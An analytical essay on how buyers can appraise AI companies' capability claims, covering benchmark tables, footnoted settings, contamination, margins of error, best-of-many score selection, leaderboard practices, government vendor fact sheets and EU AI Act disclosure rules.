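The four groups of practices still have close counterparts in AI. The clearest example of a claim that a study's design cannot support comes from the Pakistani trial of 58 doctors, which ended by calling for AI education although it had no untrained group to compare against.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it quoted an account of the model from Stripe, a customer. This resembles a practice that Boutron and colleagues list among the common forms of spin in health news, in which a journalist highlights one patient's recovery instead of the results for the whole group. Anthropic did attribute the story to Stripe, and a reader could take it as an illustration. But companies whose trials of the model went badly are unlikely to appear in a launch post.

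The Fable 5.2 table also highlights a favourable part of the results, since its FrontierCode score came from the highest effort setting. Vonk found this out from figures Anthropic had published, so a reader could have corrected the impression with some work. Where a vendor publishes no such figures, even a skilled reader cannot correct it.

Readers of claims about AI products often make the unjustified extrapolation themselves. Most of Fable 5's answers about biology came from the older Opus 4.8, so a hospital that used Fable 5's June scores to judge those answers would have been wrong about the product, even if no sentence in the launch post was false.

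Vendors sometimes make statements that don't obviously help their sales, as Anthropic did when it changed "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. A discerning reader would give that statement more weight than the Stripe story, because the company had less reason to make it. A reader who discounted all vendor claims equally would treat the two alike. That reader would also get little help in choosing a product, because nearly every launch post comes from the company selling the model, and an equal discount doesn't change how the products rank.

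No published experiment appears to have compared what people believe after reading spun and plain versions of an AI company's announcement, and nobody appears to have counted spin in AI companies' launch posts as Yavchitz and colleagues did in press releases. Research on spin has mostly been about medicine, as the Meta-Research Center observes. *Do LLMs Fall for Spin in Medical Literature?* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) involves AI, but it studies how language models, rather than people, respond to medical spin.

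The medical experiments therefore give only a rough idea of how AI buyers will respond to spin. A buyer reading a launch post gets more figures than the patients got in their news stories, which should help. But the Japanese physicians had a main result that someone else had picked out and stated plainly in both versions, and the buyer doesn't. The buyer's position is probably closest to that of Jankowski's students, who mostly believed the title even though the decisive number was on the page.

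## What a careful reader can find out from a capability claim

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Aligned" is a safety claim, which is much harder to check than the capability claim, "most intelligent". Readers can compare the capability claim with the post's 40 rows of scores and long list of footnotes. With only the post and a calculator, they can test much of it by asking the three questions that doctors ask about a drug trial.

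### Comparing the headline with the table

The quickest check is to read the company's own results table, which requires no statistics. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an outside benchmarking firm, behind three models from Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, and the same three Claude models scored between 63.6% and 65.0%.

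OpenAI could reply that it had other tests in mind, since Astra led on advanced mathematics and on puzzles set in unfamiliar environments. There is no agreed definition of intelligence, so the claim is hard to refute, but also of little use to a buyer. The model's system card (OpenAI, 2026) makes the narrower claim that Astra is "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", which compares it only with OpenAI's own models.

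OpenAI also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. The table has six rows on coding.

| Coding test | GPT-6 Astra | Best result from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
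| Internal Database Migration Tasks | 63.9% | 57.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) |

Astra leads in three rows, but in one the lead is 0.3 points, and in another the test is OpenAI's own. Astra seems to have been about as good at coding as the best Claude models of the time, and perhaps better at database migrations.

### Who ran the test and on what terms

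Eight of the 40 rows have "internal" in their names, so outsiders cannot rerun those tests. For the public benchmarks, the reader has to check whether the rival models' scores come from the same test under the same conditions, and most of the answers are in the footnotes.

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software around a model that passes it the task, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. This harness changes two settings, which OpenAI says do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* relays VentureBeat's warning that developers do not all configure their models the same way for this test, and that features such as persistent memory can change the result. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the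 benchmark's maker, vouches for Astra in the launch post. The reader can reasonably believe that Astra nearly mastered the test with this harness, but it is unknown how much of the 70-point gap would remain if Opus 5 had used it too.

On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless test files, follow the project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code." That is close to what FrontierCode's graders look for. OpenAI states that it did not tune the wording for the test and that its coding product, Codex, uses a similar message. The score is therefore realistic for Codex users, but it may favor Astra in comparisons with models that had no such instruction.

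Sometimes two companies' scores come from different tests with the same name. On BenchCAD, Astra's 95.9% is listed beside 84.3% for Fable 5.1, but the Fable score reflects three changes that Anthropic made to the test. Anthropic's tables also contain uneven comparisons. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its November model, lists cybersecurity scores of 76.3% for Anthropic and 61% for OpenAI, with a note under the table that each lab's score comes from different tasks, so the gap gives the reader almost no information. In the FrontierCode 2.0 row, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable 5.2 at the much higher "Xhigh" setting.

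Competitors sometimes check capability claims for the reader. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. It also pointed out that Fable's published result left out nine tasks on which an older fallback model had taken over, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

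Scores can also change after publication. Engadget reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and 57.7% on Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's post gives 99.9% and 57.9%. OpenAI may have revised the post after launch. It did revise the system card, whose change log entry for 22 September records an update to some of the alignment evaluations. A buyer who relies on a score should save the page and note the date.

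### What the test measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks construct validity into steps that a reader can follow. Benchmark makers start from a phenomenon, choose tasks to represent it, and decide how to score them. For GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and a model scores only if its answer exactly matches the correct one.

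A good benchmark score may not carry over to real work. If a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that students sit without calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on the benchmark and still make mistakes with the larger numbers in a company's accounts.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for the study, all from papers at leading AI conferences. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity). The reviews required judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well. The papers date from 2024 or earlier,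 so the review does not cover newer tests such as FrontierCode.

A buyer who applies these steps to Astra's table will find several rows they cannot interpret. "Internal Design Tasks, 50.0%" has no description. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI used the part that works without internet access, so the result is of limited use to a firm that wants a model to fill in forms on websites. The OSWorld result of 72.6% is also a "partial score", which presumably gives credit for unfinished tasks, so the firm should not expect Astra to complete 73% of its jobs.

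Which model comes out ahead can even depend on the scoring method. Anthropic gives two scores for each model on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark the work against a list of criteria, but Opus 5.5 wins by 1,800 to 1,785 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons.

Specialists have stronger checks. If a test measures reasoning, its ranking of models should be similar to the rankings from other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and less similar to the rankings from tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 benchmarks. The checks require many models' scores on many tests, so a buyer cannot apply them to a single launch post.

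### Questions the model may have seen before

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is the hardest threat to validity for a reader to detect, because a model that has memorized an answer gets the same score as one that solves the problem. About four in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely.

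OpenAI's post is unusually helpful because it reports Astra's scores on two versions of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the first version. OpenAI acknowledged that the older flaws in it might have been in models' training data, so it built a second version using 20 flaws from June to August 2026. On that version Astra scored 39%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

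The footnotes give explanations besides memory for the lower scores on the new flaws, so a reader can't be sure that most of the 100% was memory. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and Sol did badly partly because of a limit on the number of steps, without which it reached 11.5%. With only 20 flaws, chance could also move Astra's 39% by as much as 20 points either way. A reader can more safely conclude that Astra is better than Sol at this work and that 100% is a poor forecast of how Astra would do against a new flaw.

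SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software, was for a long time the benchmark that vendors quoted for coding. *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Readers could not have found either fault in the score tables published with new models, so they were lucky that OpenAI checked the benchmark again.

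Benchmark makers can reduce the risk that a model saw the test questions in training by keeping them private. A reader can quickly check whether the questions are private, when they were written, and whether they came from a public source.

### How large the difference is and how certain

Suppose that model A solves 78% of a 500-task benchmark and model B solves 75%, or 390 tasks against 375. The tasks are only a sample of the work the models might do, and another 500 would have given slightly different scores. If the two results were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be:

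1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.053, or about 5 points

A scored 3 points higher than B, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 points in B's favour to 8 points in A's. This evidence alone does not justify paying more for A.

The calculation overstates the margin of error if both models attempted the same 500 tasks, as they usually do. Both will solve the easy tasks and fail the hardest ones, so only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed help show which is better. Researchers call a comparison based on these tasks a paired comparison, and its margin of error depends on how many of them there are.

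| Only A solved | Only B solved | Difference | Margin | 95% range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 83 | 3 points | 5.3 | −2.3 to 8.3 |
| 60 | 45 | 3 points | 4.0 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| 30 | 15 | 3 points | 2.6 | 0.4 to 5.6 |

The top row is roughly what we would expect if the models' successes were unrelated, and it gives the same margin as the first calculation. In the bottom row the models disagree on only 45 tasks, so A's lead is probably real. The scores are 78% and 75% in all three rows, so a reader needs the result for each task to know which row applies, but launch tables give only totals. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), a paper on simulating people's behaviour, likewise draws no conclusions about small gaps between models without matched results on the same cases.

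Sometimes a reader can tell from the total scores alone whether a model's lead could be luck. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6%, Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Opus 5 scored 73.2%. These scores match 40, 36 and 30 right answers out of 41, though 41 is a guess, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% does not quite fit (34 out of 41 is 82.9%). If there were 41 problems, Astra missed one and Fable 5.1 missed five. The most favourable case for Astra is that Fable 5.1 also missed the problem Astra missed, leaving four that only Astra solved. If two models were equally good and only one of them solved each of four problems, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 could therefore be luck, but its lead over Opus 5 is too large for that.

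Reporting the best of several runs can also inflate a score. OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any of the settings that control how long a model thinks. Suppose a vendor runs a 500-task test at five equally good settings, each with a true score of 75%. Chance moves each result by about two points, and the best of five independent runs will average about two points too high. Real runs share the same tasks, so the effect should be smaller, but it could still account for part of a 3-point lead.

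Astra's post gives no margins of error, and it gives the number of tasks for only one benchmark, the set of 20 new flaws. Margins are often missing, and only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But margins are easy to include, and Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) puts one beside every score on its coding benchmark. Fable 5 got 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2, and the runner-up, Opus 4.8, got 45.3%, plus or minus 6.3, which is a clear win. The next three models scored 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8% with similar margins, so a reader can ignore their order.

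### Right once and right every time

Most benchmark scores record how often a model succeeds on a single try. Someone who wants a model to process invoices unsupervised also needs to know whether it succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

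The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. From those answers they calculated the usual single-try score and a stricter one, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four versions in a group four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
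|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure, which counts every try. Small gaps between models also grew there. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

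A reader cannot work out the strict score from the ordinary one. If GPT-6 Astra had an independent 96.8% chance of being right on each try, it would get all 16 right only 59% of the time. Its actual score was 83%, because its mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A buyer who tries a question once will see a mistake that the model always makes, but an occasional mistake can be absent from that trial and appear later.

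Easy everyday questions should give higher scores than these, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had got wrong. By the end, that panel had three Gemini models, three Claude models and one from OpenAI. The test may therefore contain more questions that Gemini and Claude get wrong, which could have helped OpenAI's models take three of the top five places. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, whose models are in the ranking, and a Gemini model marked the answers. When they had Claude Fable 5.2 recheck the answers marked wrong, it rated only 3% as possibly defensible. People got 91% of the original questions right, but they were not asked the same question four times.

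On most of the points in this section, *Humanity's First Exam* is easier to judge than a launch post. It reports margins of error, states the effort setting for every model, and keeps 432 of its 544 questions private to guard against contamination.

### Whether the result applies to the reader's own work

A hospital reading Astra's table would probably look at HealthBench Professional, where Astra scored 63.4% and the best Claude model, Fable 5, scored 60.9%. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. Fable 5.1's score of 58.1% includes answers from Opus 5, which responded whenever Fable 5.1 refused. That combined score may suit the hospital, since its staff could be switched to another model in the same way. The footnote describes the grading but not the questions, so the hospital would have to look up the benchmark to see whether it covers anything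 like summarising patients' notes.

The tested model may also be unavailable to the buyer. OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the safeguards that customers get. At launch Astra would refuse to write a working attack even to demonstrate a flaw, so a security firm that bought it for its 100% score would have got a model that refused the task. Some of the Claude scores in the same table come from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* pointed out in June that a score for Fable 5 without its safeguards describes a model the public cannot use, and that a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. At its launch Fable 5 passed flagged biology questions to Opus 4.8, for example, and Fable 5.2 passes them to Opus 5.

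The setting at which a model was tested matters just as much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that at its maximum setting the model took an average of 44 minutes and cost $26.54 for each task in the firm's index. Few offices would pay that to draft a letter, and at a cheaper setting the model would perform worse than the table shows. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 tries right 67.6% of the time at its highest setting and 35.3% at low effort. Other models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, did about as well at low effort as at their highest setting, so a reader cannot assume that every model's score drops by the same amount.

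OpenAI also notes that it tested its models in its research environment or through its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers. That is a small reason for caution for someone choosing a subscription. A larger one is that few of the 40 rows resemble what most people ask a chatbot. Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday work, which is probably more useful to an ordinary customer than any row of its table. The page can narrow the choice, but a buyer would still need to try the remaining models on their own tasks.

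### Knowledge and time

Nobody appears to have timed readers doing these checks, so the times below are rough estimates for a single launch post.

| Check | Knowledge it needs | Time | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the headline with the table | How to read a table | 10 minutes | Almost anyone |
| Read the footnotes for settings, tools and safeguards | What effort settings, harnesses and fallback models are | An hour | Software developers, IT staff |
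| Find out what a benchmark's tasks are | The work being tested, and some practice with technical papers | Half a day for each benchmark | A specialist in that work, with help |
| Work out the margin on a difference | One formula, and the number of tasks | 10 minutes, once the reader has found the number | People who remember a statistics course |
| Look for contamination | How the benchmark's makers built it and when | An hour for warning signs; weeks for proof | Mostly researchers |
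| Match the test to one's own use | One's own tasks, budget and volume of work | A few hours | The buyer, better than anyone else |

A person choosing a subscription might do only the first check, which was enough to weaken two of OpenAI's headline claims. A software firm could do most of the checks in a day or two. A hospital has people who know its work very well, but they may struggle with the statistics, as the doctors tested in Connecticut did.

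System cards take far longer to read. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on another card of more than 200 pages, mainly covers what had changed since the previous cards, because new ones now come so often. That works for someone who read the earlier cards, but a small firm buying its first model would have to start from the beginning. Astra's successor appeared eleven weeks after Astra launched.

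Published guides can help with some of this work. *How to Read Articles That Use Machine Learning*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, is a 2019 guide to medical studies, part of a series for doctors that began at McMaster. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for people who build benchmarks, and a buyer can turn its items into questions for a vendor. Two good questions are whether the benchmark's makers defined exactly what they were measuring, and whether they checked that the tasks represent the whole range of the work.

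## What vendors' documents leave out

The footnotes in OpenAI's launch post let a reader check much of it, but many published results come without such notes. When a company runs a test and never mentions it, even a careful reader cannot tell that anything is missing.

### Scores without settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audits 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The researchers built the audit into a website meant mainly as a reading aid. Most of the data came from a community repository that collects scores from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. The researchers' software matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method.

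For each combination, they checked whether the record included the temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, and the maximum output length. A model that reaches that length before it finishes reasoning will get the question wrong. For tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and any limits on the run. Such limits can greatly affect results, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the new software flaws.

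At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations, and no record of an agent test included the plan or the limits. In 180 cases, both developers and outsiders had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of the two basic settings on average, and the developers' records included neither.

The 96.5% probably overstates how much companies leave out, because the audit covers only what was entered in the repository. If someone copied a score from a system card but not the settings printed beside it, the result would count as undocumented. Other settings mattered more in Astra's launch table than the two basic ones the audit checks. A vendor could report both basic settings, leave out the effort setting and still pass.

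Another way to check a score is to compare it with someone else's, but this is rarely possible because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. That party was usually not the model's developer. For example, outsiders had reported 186 of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5. The developer was the only source most often for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and least often for public safety benchmarks (0.8%), though the collection cannot include safety evidence that companies withhold.

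Organisations that scored the same model on the same measure often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is 5 points on a test marked out of 100, in 94 of 181 such groups (51.9%). The share falls to 7.2% across all of the roughly 900 pairs of a model and a benchmark with scores from more than one source, probably because many of those sources used different measures.

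Some of the disagreements must be due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling error, which can move a score by 5 points on a benchmark with a few hundred tasks. Others are too large for chance to explain. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, reported scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% and another at 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models under one name. Reuel and colleagues warn that their software can also confuse benchmarks with similar names, which would make disagreement look more common than it is.

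The audit also scored each benchmark on 28 items, including its purpose, intended uses and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or three items. That figure reflects the audit's own coverage more than the benchmark makers' documentation habits, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplied most of the items. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%.

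*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 things a model card should explain, drawn largely from published guidelines on AI ethics, and checks for them in ten cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All ten cards covered the quality of the data, the training or the results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and four advised users on reducing them. None explained how the developer had protected the model from attack. Five of the ten came from a group that earlier studies had praised, so an average card probably covers less. But ten cards are too few for firm percentages, and the leading companies' system cards give far more space to risk.

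### What companies tell government buyers

Cities and housing agencies often buy finished products that small companies have built on another company's model. To learn more about such products, the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the AI FactSheet. This form has 23 open questions for vendors on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance. More than 300 public organisations use it, and the coalition keeps a searchable public register of completed sheets.

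In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation scored the answers separately on a three-point scale, then settled their differences.

Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other vendors gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but did not describe the test questions, so readers could not interpret it. None of the vendors who reported results had used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products. Answers about training data also lacked detail, and 22 sheets got the lowest score for them. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

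Vendors did best at describing what a product was for, and 16 sheets got the top score for this. An agency could therefore begin to answer the third question of critical appraisal, whether a product suits its own use. More than half of the sheets contained nothing it could appraise for the first two questions, about validity and results.

The interviews help explain why. Because the register is public and searchable, a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some vendors answered the question about performance with time savings, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report. That is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how often the reports are wrong.

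Vendors also feared that competitors would see what they disclosed. Under American public records laws, anyone can ask to see much of what a company sends to a government, and several vendors regarded their methods as their main advantage. Other vendors could not answer because they did not know. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on GPT-4 has no access to the data OpenAI used for training. More confidentiality might persuade a cautious vendor to answer fully, but it would not help one that lacks the information.

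Officials valued the sheets anyway, mostly for starting conversations. One described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them as a "gotcha". Even a vague answer can lead to a better question, as when a vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process" and an agency could ask who did the reviewing and what they looked for. Not every official wanted technical detail, and one cared only about whether the product solved the problem. Agencies also relied on security and management certificates, which cover a company's general practices, not whether its AI gives correct answers.

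This partly supports the argument that trained buyers can ask vendors for what is missing, but the study did not follow any purchases to see how often vendors supplied it. Kuehnert and her colleagues also volunteered in the coalition and recruited many of their interviewees through it, so both sides may have been more cooperative than usual. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone.

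### Trials that never reached the journals

Officials can see when a vendor leaves a box on a form empty, but not when it reports results selectively, because the results they receive look complete.

Researchers can measure the problem well in medicine because a company seeking approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in medical journals. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, gives the counts.

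| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as a success | Published as not a success | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 48 (94%) reported as successes. According to the FDA, only 38 of the full set of 74 trials (51%) had succeeded. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. By appraising the articles critically, the doctor could have caught some of the 11 failed trials that journals presented as successes, provided the articles still mentioned the original primary outcome, but could not have appraised the 22 unpublished trials.

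Reporting improved after the leading journals' rule on registering trials took effect in 2005 and a 2007 American law required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 successful trials and seven of the 15 others (47%). For the older drugs, by the same paper's count, they had accurately reported 11% of unsuccessful trials. Selective reporting had inflated the apparent effect of the older drugs by 0.10 standard deviations and that of the newer ones by 0.05, from 0.24 to 0.29.

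The new rules may not explain all of the improvement, since the newer trials were also about three times as large. The improvement was also uneven. The FDA knew of seven trials of the drug vilazodone. Two had succeeded, and journals had published only those two.

AI companies appear to have no public register where they must list their tests before running them. The form that Reuel and colleagues designed has a space for a link to a plan written before testing, and it was blank for all 635 benchmarks. Because the form was new, the blanks are weak evidence about what researchers had planned, but readers would have had no way to find a company's original plan and compare it with the published results.

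### The best of ten

A company can publish only true numbers and still inflate a score by testing a model at several effort settings, or testing many versions of it, and publishing only the best result.

Suppose a company has ten equally good variants of a model, each of which would get 75% right on an endless supply of similar tasks. The company tests each variant on a different set of 500 tasks, so the scores have a standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, of about 2 points. One variant might score 73%, another 76% and a third 78%, and the company publishes the highest of the ten scores.

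A score 3 points too high is 1.5 standard errors above the truth. Any one variant has a 93.3% chance of staying below that mark. The chance that all ten stay below it is:

0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

If a vendor publishes the highest of ten scores, each with a standard error of 2 points, the published score will be at least 3 points too high about half the time. On average it will be about 3.1 points too high, because the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle (1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1).

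| Equal variants tested | Average excess in the best score | How often the usual 95% margin misses the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 5% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 12% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 22% |
| 27 | 4.0 points | 50% |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 72% |

A reader who sees a score of 78% on 500 tasks can use the formula in the previous section to calculate a margin of error of about 4 points. The formula assumes that the company ran only one test. If the company ran 27 and published the best score, the true score will fall outside that margin about half the time, even if the reader's arithmetic is correct. A 3-point lead over a rival that tested only one model could come entirely from picking the best score.

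As with the effort settings, the excess is smaller when all the variants attempt the same tasks. Some variants really are better than others, so a company helps its customers by releasing the best one. It can remove the lucky part of the score by retesting that variant on new tasks and publishing the new result instead.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, is a well-documented case. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses the votes to rate each model, and AI companies advertise their models' high rankings.

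Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only one score. In a sample of votes collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google.

To see how much a company could gain, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A company that could choose between the copies would publish the one with the higher score. They also entered two slightly different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

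Their estimate of what a company gains by testing many variants is much less reliable. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, although testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the findings. LMArena said that the paper's simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary, and that in its own simulation a company gained about 11 points by testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. It also said that the gain fades as new votes come in after release, that any company may test variants privately, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that Singh and colleagues confused picking a lucky score with picking a better variant, and that helping companies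 pick better variants is part of a benchmark's job.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The organisers depend on the site's reputation, and several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on it. The organisers are right that fresh votes remove the luck, just as a second test would in the example of the ten variants. But fresh votes do not reveal the scores that nobody publishes. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison, who made this objection, thought those scores would help people see how good each company is at building useful models.

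Accurate votes can also mislead if the model on the leaderboard is not the one people can get, as happened with Llama 4. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that anyone could download as a separate entry.

The site has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, a score based on votes from before a model's release is marked preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that lets the public try a model early must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results in private. A buyer who wants to know whether a rating belongs to the only variant tested or the best of 27 will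 have to ask the company.

### What the law requires

The European Union (EU) AI Act already requires companies to disclose some information about their models, with separate duties for general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* contains the main text on general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Article 13* sets out the duties for high-risk systems.

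| Who receives the information | What the company must provide | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Enough to give them a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations | Now |
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, if they ask | Documentation of how the company tested the model, with the results | Now |
| The public | A summary of the content used to train the model | Now |
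| Organisations that use a high-risk AI system | Instructions that cover its accuracy, robustness and limitations | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The law thus entitles the authorities to see evaluation results for general-purpose models, but does not specifically entitle buyers to them. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that a company building on a model must receive. The list includes the model's intended tasks, licence, size, accepted formats and information about training and testing data, but not test scores. A company could argue that it needs the scores to have a "good understanding" of a model's limits, and the developer could reply that the Act also protects trade secrets. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these two documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk" as the Act defines it.

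A hospital that only subscribes to a chatbot is not building an AI system, so these rules do not require the model's developer to tell it more than the public can read. A small firm that sells software to the hospital would receive more information, which could help with the problem American vendors described when they filled in the FactSheet.

The duty to tell users how accurate a high-risk system is would come closest to giving them evidence for judging a vendor's claims. It was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as medical devices. The amendment also weakened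 a duty related to training users. Companies that provide or use AI systems must now support their staff in learning about AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure that staff knew enough.

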